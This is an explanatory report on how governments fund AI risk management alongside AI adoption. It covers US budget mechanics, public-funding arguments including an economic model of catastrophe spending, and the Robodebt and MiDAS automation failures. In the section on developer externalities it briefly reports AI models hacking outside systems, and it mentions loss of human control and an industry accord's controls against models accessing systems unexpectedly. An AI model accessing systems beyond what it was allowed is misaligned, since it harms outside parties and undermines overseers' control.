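# Government funding for managing AI risks alongside AI adoption

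## What does it mean for a government to fund AI risk management?

Governments fund both the adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) and the management of its risks, and they spend more on adoption. AI adoption means buying, building and using AI in public services and administration, or subsidising its use in the economy. AI risk management means finding, testing for, reducing and monitoring the harms an AI system may cause. A tax office that licenses a chatbot for its helpline is funding adoption. If it also pays someone to check how often the chatbot gives taxpayers wrong advice, it is funding risk management too.

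Eleven US agencies reported a total of 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Their uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) rose from 32 to 282. It is harder to tell whether funding for managing the risks has kept pace, partly because a single budget line often pays for both adoption and risk management.

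### Two kinds of risk

Agency-use risks are harms from a public body's own use of AI, such as a wrongly refused benefit. Major AI risks are large-scale harms from advanced AI wherever anyone uses it, such as cyberattacks or weapons developed with its help, or loss of human control over the system. An agency can deal with an agency-use risk itself by fixing the tool or switching it off, but it cannot do this to a model that a private company built and someone else is using to plan an attack.

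The main US rules on agencies' AI cover only the AI that agencies develop, use or buy for themselves. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) contains these rules. Russell Vought issued the memorandum as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the budget request and issues binding management rules to agencies. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Vought presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency relies on it to decide who gets a benefit or to detect fraud. The memorandum does not cover the regulation of private uses of AI or the development of tests and standards for the public or for government as a whole, so an agency could comply with all of it without spending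 anything on major AI risks.

A single budget line can pay for managing either kind of risk, or both, and may also fund adoption. The White House's *Information Technology and Cybersecurity Funding*, a chapter of the fiscal 2025 budget request, has a $70 million line for safeguards on agencies' own AI and for Chief AI Officers, who promote AI use in each agency and oversee its risks. That money concerns agency-use risks. A $300 million line on the same page covers both major AI risks and the advancement of AI "for public good". Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, in *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, quote another mixed line from the same request, $65 million for the Department of Commerce to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI". Most of the description under that heading concerns testing and guidance, but the figure isn't divided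 between safeguarding and promotion.

### What the money buys

Governments fund AI risk management through three channels. The most ordinary is safeguards inside agencies, where the money pays for staff hours and contracts to test tools before launch, train the caseworkers who will rely on them, and hear appeals from people who think the tool got it wrong. US agencies must do these things for high-impact AI under a set of "minimum practices". These safeguards help the government make fewer bad decisions of its own.

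Governments also fund public institutes that test advanced models, and this is the main channel for managing major AI risks. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The money pays for specialists and computing power, which the institutes use to evaluate what a model can do if misused. According to Kraprayoon and colleagues, the White House wanted the US institute to write guidelines and benchmarks and to carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

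The same request included $455 million for the Department of Energy, part of it for tools to check whether an AI system can produce output that poses a nuclear, biological or chemical threat. Kraprayoon and colleagues argue that other agencies could not easily do this work, because Energy's staff already know nuclear hazards and handle highly classified information. But this money, too, was requested both to advance AI in science and to make AI safe.

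Research grants pay universities and laboratories to develop methods that do not yet exist. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that NIST officials said there are no well-defined, universal tests for AI because AI services are so varied and complex. Researchers must develop such tests before agencies or testing institutes can buy them. Grants also pay to train people. The Energy line included support for training new researchers, but its stated aim was to meet demand for AI talent generally, with no guarantee that any of them would work on safety.

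### From request to spending

A US president cannot fund AI risk management alone. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law, and Congress makes the law. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the process. For a programme in fiscal 2025, which began on October 1, 2024, the steps are roughly as follows.

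1. Agency submission. The agency starts drafting about 18 months ahead, in spring 2023, and sends its request to OMB in late summer or early autumn.
2. OMB review. OMB checks the request against the President's priorities and returns it with changes, a step that officials call the "passback". The agency can appeal to OMB's director and sometimes to the President.
3. President's request. The President sends Congress one consolidated budget, due by the first Monday in February. It is a statement of what the President wants, and Congress can ignore it.
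4. Authorization. A law permits the programme to exist and may suggest a sum. Under congressional rules that sum is a ceiling, and Congress has no duty to provide any of it. Many programmes already have their authorization from an earlier year.
5. Appropriation. Congress provides the money, normally through 12 yearly bills. When the bills are late, it passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution, which typically bars agencies from starting anything they had no money for the year before.
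6. Spending. OMB releases the money in instalments, and the agency signs contracts and pays staff.

The bar on new starts can delay AI risk management while AI adoption continues. Under stopgap funding, an agency can continue last year's chatbot contract but has to wait to set up a new testing team.

These steps describe discretionary funding, which Congress decides each year. Mandatory funding comes from a standing law instead. Under Social Security, for example, the government pays everyone who qualifies until Congress changes the law. Programmes of this sort make up most federal spending. Mandatory funding also includes other money that Congress provides outside the appropriations bills, such as the roughly $1.7 billion that GAO counted for AI efforts across the government in a 2025 budget law. A risk management programme with several years of mandatory money does not need Congress to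 renew its funding every year, but Congress must first pass a separate law to create it.

An unfunded mandate is a duty imposed on a public body without the money to carry it out. Vought's memorandum is an example, since he told agencies to "allocate appropriate resources" to its requirements but supplied none. Agencies may not spend more than Congress appropriates, so the hours officials spend on the new duties are taken from other work.

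A set-aside is a share of a budget that a rule reserves for a stated purpose. The closest equivalent Saturno describes is the proviso, a clause in an appropriation that allots a specific amount to one activity within a larger account. Congress more often puts such detail in the committee reports that accompany a bill. Agencies can generally move money between activities within an account, though they often have to notify the committees. An agency can therefore redirect money for AI testing more easily if the sum appears only in a committee report than if it appears in the text of the law.

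Parliamentary systems work differently. In the United Kingdom, only the government may propose spending. Members of parliament outside the government can vote to cut a department's spending plan but not to raise it, according to the Institute for Government and the Hansard Society. These plans generally carry out decisions that ministers have already made in a Budget or Spending Review, according to the Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Supply Estimates*. Money that a British government announces for AI safety is therefore much more likely to arrive than money a US president requests.

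### An invented example

Suppose an agency buys a $2 million tool to screen benefit claims. The tool reads each application, predicts whether it is valid, and sends doubtful ones to a caseworker. This example and all its figures are invented.

| Item | First-year cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | $1,000,000 | The right to run the tool |
| Data | $400,000 | Cleaning and linking old claim records |
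| Integration | $600,000 | Connecting the tool to the claims system |
| Adoption, total | $2,000,000 | |
| Testing | $150,000 | Measuring error rates on past claims before launch |
| Staff training | $100,000 | Teaching caseworkers when to distrust the tool |
| Monitoring | $100,000 | Checking whether errors rise after launch |
| Appeals route | $150,000 | Caseworkers who decide disputed claims again |
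| Risk management, total | $500,000 | |

The full cost is $2.5 million. Suppose the agency gets $2.2 million and has to save $300,000. It can't cut much from licences or integration, because there is no tool without them. If it cut the data work, the tool would soon visibly fail. The agency would probably keep some testing, since managers want to know that the tool runs before they announce it. The easiest way to close the gap is to drop the monitoring and the appeals route and halve the training, which saves exactly $300,000 and still lets the tool launch on time.

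Monitoring and appeals are easy to drop because most of their cost comes after launch, when the project already looks finished. The harm from dropping them also falls on claimants, and losses such as unpaid rent do not appear in the agency's accounts.

Some evidence supports this pattern, but it is limited. Army officials told GAO that government buyers often underestimate the total cost of AI because they consider the cost of training a model and overlook the infrastructure it needs over time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool to help draft disaster plans for local communities. To meet its deadlines, FEMA used an existing contract whose terms did not allow it to require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

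In GAO's earlier review of generative AI, seven of twelve agencies reported trouble funding it. Commerce officials said they needed to balance it against other computer upgrades, and NASA officials cited the resources needed for staff training programmes. This evidence is consistent with the example of the invented agency but doesn't prove that real agencies make the same trade-off. FEMA lacked time rather than money, and neither review documents an agency that gave up an appeals route to pay for licences.

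### Why the totals are hard to count

Some spending supports both AI adoption and risk management, so the division between them is less clear than the table suggests. Vought lists quality data, privacy and security among the things agencies should pay for to "accelerate and scale AI adoption". The same memorandum requires a written impact assessment for high-impact AI, which must cover the quality of the data. The $400,000 that the invented agency spends on cleaning its records therefore serves both purposes and can't be divided between them.

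Security has the same problem on a far larger scale. In its 2025 request, the White House counted about $13 billion for civilian cybersecurity separately from AI. Some of that money would presumably protect AI systems from tampering, but the chapter gives no figure for it.

Testing is also hard to classify. The Department of Veterans Affairs tested a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. GAO reports that officials retired it in January 2023, before it went into regular use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. This was a purchasing decision, but to make it, officials had to ask how well the tool worked, as would anyone worried about missed warnings.

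The definition can greatly change the share of spending that counts as risk management. In the invented agency, a strict count would include only the appeals route, because a buyer who cared only about efficiency would still want the other items. Risk management is then 6 percent of the $2.5 million. Counting all four items makes it 20 percent, and adding the data work brings it to 36 percent. Vought asks Chief AI Officers to support their agencies' efforts to track AI spending but gives no rule for dividing it, so an agency could report any of these figures in good faith.

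## Why should public money pay for managing AI risks?

Supporters of public funding for AI risk management make five main arguments: the state's duty of care, the economics of safety research, the need for independent test results, public trust, and insurance against catastrophe. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another, and they justify very different amounts of spending.

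### The state's duty of care

The argument from duty starts from the power a government has over people. A customer who dislikes how one bank uses AI can move to another, but someone claiming unemployment benefit has only one government to claim from, and its decision has the force of law. The argument's moral premise is that anyone who holds this kind of power must take reasonable care to use it correctly and must let people challenge mistakes. Testing the tool and hearing appeals cost money, so a government that pays for the tool should also pay for these safeguards.

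People who claim benefits can hardly pay for safeguards on the automated tools used to assess their claims, since those who most need to appeal have just been refused benefits. The best-known failures of such tools are Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system, which wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing money or committing fraud.

An opponent can accept all this and still deny that managing AI risks needs separate funding. The duty applies to the decision, whether a person or a tool makes it. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 6 percent of claims and the tool wrongly refuses 3 percent, the agency might do more good by checking its caseworkers. It could also meet its duty by not buying the tool. The best reply is that a fault in the tool affects every file of the same kind from the day it goes live, while a caseworker who misreads a rule affects only their own files. That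 is a good reason to pay for testing before launch and monitoring afterwards.

The duty covers only agency-use risks, though. It gives a government no reason to study a private company's model that no agency uses.

### Safety research and harm to outsiders

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer can't easily reserve for paying customers. Knowledge about AI safety often fits this description. Suppose that a reliable test for whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of six AI companies (the figures are invented). No single company would pay $10 million for a $3 million benefit, and each would rather wait for another to publish the test. If a government paid for the test and gave it away, the companies alone would gain $18 million, which is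 more than the test cost.

The case for public funding also rests on harm to people outside the industry. If a model helps an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on patients who never did business with the developer. Economists call this an externality, and a company that doesn't bear the harm has too little reason to prevent it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu also describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic outlined a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People with no stake in the company would share those risks without sharing the investors'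 gains.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones writes that AI laboratories' actions have "huge externalities". He thinks that without intervention, the result is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some people could be better off with nobody worse off.

Even if companies spend too little on safety, it doesn't follow that taxpayers should make up the difference. Public funding is a natural remedy when the problem is that useful knowledge is a public good. But when the problem is an externality, the usual remedy is to make the company bear the cost, as when a government taxes a factory's pollution.

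### Should the developers pay?

Many people think AI developers should pay, because they create the major risks and expect to profit from the technology. A government could charge them fees, let victims sue them, or require them to hire auditors.

Fees would move the cost to the industry, while the government would still decide how to spend the money. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, to fund safety research, but leaves the question for further study.

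The case for charging developers is weaker when the risk comes from a government agency's own use of AI. An agency that decides to screen benefit claims with an AI tool creates the risk itself, and the vendor would probably add any fee to the tool's price.

Under liability law, a court can make a company compensate the people it has harmed. This works best when victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford the damages, but both conditions may fail in a catastrophe. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. By that measure, a disaster that killed one in a hundred Americans, about 3.4 million people, would cause a loss of $34 trillion, which is 17 times the $2 trillion valuation in Anthropic's prospectus. A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent a loss that large.

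The United States is now trying private payment for managing AI risks, in the form of audits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The commitments are voluntary, and "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

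The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they agreed, with SpaceX in place of xAI. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. One purpose of the controls is to ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

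These checks cost taxpayers very little, but the companies are hiring the auditors who will judge them, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Stan also points out that the companies set no date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

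A government could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditors itself and billing the companies. It would still need to employ people who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Private payment can therefore reduce the public cost of managing major AI risks, but probably can't eliminate it.

Others say that regulation is cheaper than spending. A law that barred companies from releasing untested models would cost the Treasury little, because the developers would pay for the tests. But much of the saving comes from shifting the cost to companies, which may pass it on to customers. Regulators also need inspectors and tests that work, and NIST officials told GAO that no universal tests for AI exist. Regulation also faces a political obstacle in the United States, where the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating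 them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### Test results that do not come from the seller

A government buys AI systems and also has to prepare for what other people may do with them. In both cases, the developer knows more about the system than the government does and gains from a favourable test result. A government that sees only the developer's results can't easily tell whether a product is safe or just well presented. It should therefore pay for some tests that the developer doesn't control.

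The US government relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate advanced models. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models so that CAISI can lead evaluations before release, according to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Private auditors could do some of this work, but few of them could check a model's answers against classified knowledge of nuclear weapons.

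Public money doesn't guarantee independence, though. If companies share their models by agreement, the testers need the companies' goodwill, and they may also hope to work for those companies later. A public body can then start to serve the industry it is supposed to check, which economists call "capture". The government also has reasons to want good test results. In the 2025 budget request, the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, sought money to "promote" AI as well as to safeguard it.

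Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework that supports the government's reviews of advanced models. They objected to a "confidential process" that gives the government priority access. Testers have good reason to hide how a model helped with a weapon, but that reason doesn't extend to the rules of the review. Without the rules, outsiders can't judge whether a government test is stricter than the company's own.

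Free testing is also a subsidy. If CAISI finds a dangerous flaw before release, the developer gets a valuable service from specialists paid by taxpayers. Charging developers a fee would address this without giving them control of the test. The argument for public money is strongest when officials will use the result, for instance to decide whether to buy a model or to warn hospitals about a new kind of attack.

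### Trust and adoption

Some supporters of AI adoption want safeguards because they think safeguards will increase adoption. People avoid tools they distrust, and officials abandon tools that keep failing. Testing and monitoring catch failures and give users a reason to trust the tools. A government that wants its staff and citizens to use AI should therefore pay for testing and monitoring.

Industry leaders made this case when they signed the Accord. "Safety is how trust is earned," said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in remarks that Basu quotes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that "the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Both men's companies sell AI products or the chips used to run them, and neither man offered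 evidence that safeguards increase adoption. The eleven agencies in GAO's review nearly doubled their uses of AI between 2023 and 2024, so distrust was not stopping them. Better safeguards might still have made adoption faster or more durable.

If safeguards help adoption, agencies and vendors already have a reason to pay for them. Extra public money or a binding rule would matter mainly where managers care more about this year's launch than about errors that appear two years later. Safeguards might also increase public trust without improving safety, as when nobody checks whether a certified tool is reliable.

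Safeguards can also delay useful services. Suppose that the invented benefits agency handles 3,000 claims a month and that its new tool would pay each claimant 10 days sooner. A month of extra testing would then add 30,000 days of waiting across all claimants. Suppose also that, without this testing, the tool would refuse 30 claims a month (1 percent) that caseworkers would have approved, leaving each of those claimants without money for 180 days. That would add up to 5,400 days of hardship for each month the fault remained. If the extra testing removed the fault, the hardship avoided would make up for the delay in almost six months, or in less than three weeks if the error rate were 10 percent.

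So the objection is reasonable when errors are rare and the service is urgent, but the agency doesn't know its error rate until it does some testing. A trial with a few hundred claims could give it a first estimate while most claimants continued with the old system.

### Insurance against catastrophe

A government should spend something each year to guard against a small chance that advanced AI will kill a great many people, for the same reason that a household buys fire insurance although its house will probably never burn down. But insurance pays out after a fire, and nobody could collect after human extinction, so spending on AI risk is worthwhile only if it prevents or limits the harm.

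Jones tries to calculate how much a society should spend. The first step is the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life. This figure is a way of pricing small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. For a 1 percent risk the sum is:

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 a person

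That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones suggests that if the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost and pay 5 to 10 percent of their income each year. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones admits there is little sense that 4 percent was the best amount.

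The $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk. To allow for spending that removes only part of it, Jones builds a model in which one typical person divides an income, y, between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period, normally ten years, there is a single chance, δ(x), that everyone dies. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

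Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the life that follows if people survive, and β reduces that value because it comes later. The best choice is the point where one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula for s, the share of income that should go to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

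Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first tries a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a life worth 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

The full model's baseline also assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

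| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, ten years away | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
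| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger is 5 years away | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions and risks between zero and 2 percent. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs where the optimal level was zero fell to 12.8 percent.

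### Does the spending lower the risk?

This calculation depends on the premise that money reduces the risk, and Jones has no measurements of how much. The assumptions about effectiveness are illustrative and range from useless to almost fully effective. Jones shows that the best amount to spend falls to zero if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if the original risk is 0.1 percent.

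The baseline result looks too high even on Jones's assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. This lowers the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost. Using consumption of $56,000 a person instead of GDP lowers the cost to about $88,000, still far more than the benefit.

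The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones calculates that people would pay 60 percent of one year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk, then compares this with spending measured as a share of ten years' GDP. As a share of ten years' GDP, people would pay 6 percent. Jones's test for whether any spending is worthwhile requires a score above 1, and this correction lowers the baseline score from 3 to 0.3, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones repeats in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, but the corrected baseline figures don't support that claim.

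Some spending would be worthwhile if the risk were higher. With the units corrected and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the first dollar buys about 41 cents' worth of safety at a 1 percent risk, but about $2 worth at a 5 percent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. These estimates are opinions about an event with no precedent. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* also objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, would harm humans, without examining its incentives to help or harm them.

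Another economic study, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), finds that even at the low end of experts' risk estimates, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. The study assumes that these payments make a good outcome certain, so its result is the most that certainty would be worth. It calls current underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", but that follows only if more spending would greatly reduce the risk.

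Smaller programmes are much easier to justify. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the $300 million in the 2025 request would be worth spending if it prevented 30 expected deaths. A 1 percent risk of death for each of 340 million Americans amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths, so the programme would need to remove less than one part in 100,000 of that risk. This calculation doesn't need Jones's model, and it is the best form of the insurance argument for a modest budget.

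The low threshold also calls for caution, because almost any project could claim to meet it. Some projects might even raise the risk, for example if officials relied on a weak test and concluded that a dangerous model was safe. Nobody can directly measure whether a project lowers the chance of extinction, but a government can check whether testers found serious flaws, whether developers fixed them, and whether the fixes withstood new attacks.

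Even good results on those checks wouldn't show that taxpayers should pay, because Jones's model uses one typical person to represent all of society and has no separate government or AI companies. To get from "society should spend more" to "the government should spend more", supporters of the insurance argument still need a reason why developers won't or can't pay.

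## What happens when governments automate without paying for safeguards?

There are no data on how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, but some harms from governments' own automated systems are on record. Two of the best-documented cases are Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, and the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which handled the state's unemployment claims. In both, a government let a computer decide whether people owed money and removed most of the checks that staff used to make before such decisions.

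Both mainly applied rules that people had written, so neither was AI in the modern sense. A machine learning system works out its own rules from examples. Catherine Holmes, the retired judge who led a Royal Commission (a public inquiry with power to compel evidence) into Robodebt, described its automation as a "system of business rules" and "extremely rigid", quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did involve a self-learning risk model, alongside harsh repayment rules. The tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned in 2021.

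Governments can make the same budgeting mistakes with AI and run the same risk of issuing wrong decisions faster than people can challenge them. A lawyer could see Robodebt's flaw by reading its central rule, but nobody can read a learned model that way. An agency has to find the model's faults by running it on cases where the agency already knows the right answer. Testing therefore probably matters more for AI than these two cases suggest.

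### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian law ties income support to what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone who loses work gets help straight away. But employers reported only totals to the tax office, often for a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared those totals with the income people had declared while on benefits, and told them to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the total, the system spread it evenly over the period the employer had given. An employer could give the whole financial year even for someone who had worked only part of it, according to Holmes's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Wherever the average was more than a person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.

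In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, in which she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. It then calculates that she earned A$600 over the limit in each fortnight on benefits, and that the government overpaid her by A$300 each time. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$3,900, and a 10 percent penalty brings it to A$4,290.

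Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year. Most people on income support did not have one.

### The savings came first

Robodebt entered the May 2015 budget as the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. An older programme had used the same tax data, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to review. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer supply exact pay details. Robodebt took on 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, more than 14 times as many for each of those years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* shows that the predicted savings depended on keeping officers out of most of these cases.

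The department moved the work to the recipients instead. They had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The invented benefits agency described earlier dropped its safeguards to fit a tool into the budget, whereas the Australian programme set out to save the expense of having officers check each file.

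The savings estimate was poor in any case, because officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches in old records meant many uncollected debts. A mismatch doesn't prove an overpayment, and staff had probably already recovered most of the money by reviewing the worst 20,000 files from each year.

Full operation began in September 2016, before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot. The department was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. It had put off testing the online screens with users until 2017. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged income, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

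That system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The government therefore still paid for extra staff, but only after the false debts.

In November 2019, the Australian government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone, and it closed the scheme, known as Robodebt, in June 2020. By then it had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation.

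The victims' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission, and the government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025. The Federal Court approved it on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. People who chose an individual assessment will start receiving money in mid-2028, about 12 years after the first online letters.

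### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan began using MiDAS on new unemployment claims in October 2013. The system searched for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported, and could turn them into findings of fraud. One source of error resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that some people hadn't earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The state also ran MiDAS on claims from the previous six years, as one of its lawyers disclosed in court (InsuranceNewsNet, *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*).

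People had 30 days to contest a finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the alleged sum from their wages or tax refunds. Many never received notice, according to the state auditor's reports described by Michigan Public (2016).

The agency cut several hundred staff at about the time MiDAS arrived. In a September 2014 report quoted by Government Technology, the firm CSG said that work on old cases made up 33 percent of the agency's workload and that it expected the backlog to continue. Until August 2015, MiDAS could decide fraud cases with no human backup.

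The error rate most often quoted for MiDAS, 93 percent, comes from a partial review. The state reexamined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the computer had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The full review, completed in August 2017, covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved.

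These are rates of false fraud findings. Most of the people wrongly accused had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. In an interim count, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists "no overpayment" as the reason for only 5 percent of reversals. MiDAS was therefore right about overpayments much more often than the 93 percent suggests, though a false accusation of fraud still exposed people to heavy penalties.

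The state began refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action by people accused through MiDAS.

### Savings and costs

| | Robodebt (A$ million) | MiDAS (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings promised | 4,772 | Not given in the state's review |
| Savings delivered | 406 | Not given in the state's review |
| Cost of running and closing the scheme | 971 | Not given in the state's review |
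| Later settlement, with costs | Up to 548.5 | 20 |
| Money returned to people | 751 | 20.8 |

Robodebt's promised savings grew from the original A$1.7 billion because the government extended the scheme in later budgets. In 2023, the Royal Commission put the scheme's net loss at A$565 million. The second settlement, reached later, raises the loss to as much as A$1.11 billion. Refunds aren't an additional loss, because the government was returning money that people had never owed.

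A more careful government could not have obtained the full A$4.8 billion in the table, because much of it depended on finding debts that didn't exist. The realistic alternative was a lawful programme that checked fewer files and promised much less, which would have been harder to justify as a budget measure.

### Would testing and appeals have caught the fault?

Australian officials knew about the fault before the launch. In 2014, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with those staff had calculated by hand and found that just over 95 percent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with it. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a briefing that the law would have to change. By March, officials had removed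 all mention of averaging from the Cabinet proposal and promised "no change" in how the Department of Human Services assessed income.

Extra money for testing would have added little to this. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while preparing the proposal and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. It cleared four other people. Holmes had also faulted Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, for not asking why the legal problem had disappeared. The anti-corruption inquiry attributed his failure to notice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

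Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge the ruling but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions of this kind, so most claimants had no way of knowing about the ruling. Holmes concluded that individual reviews "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

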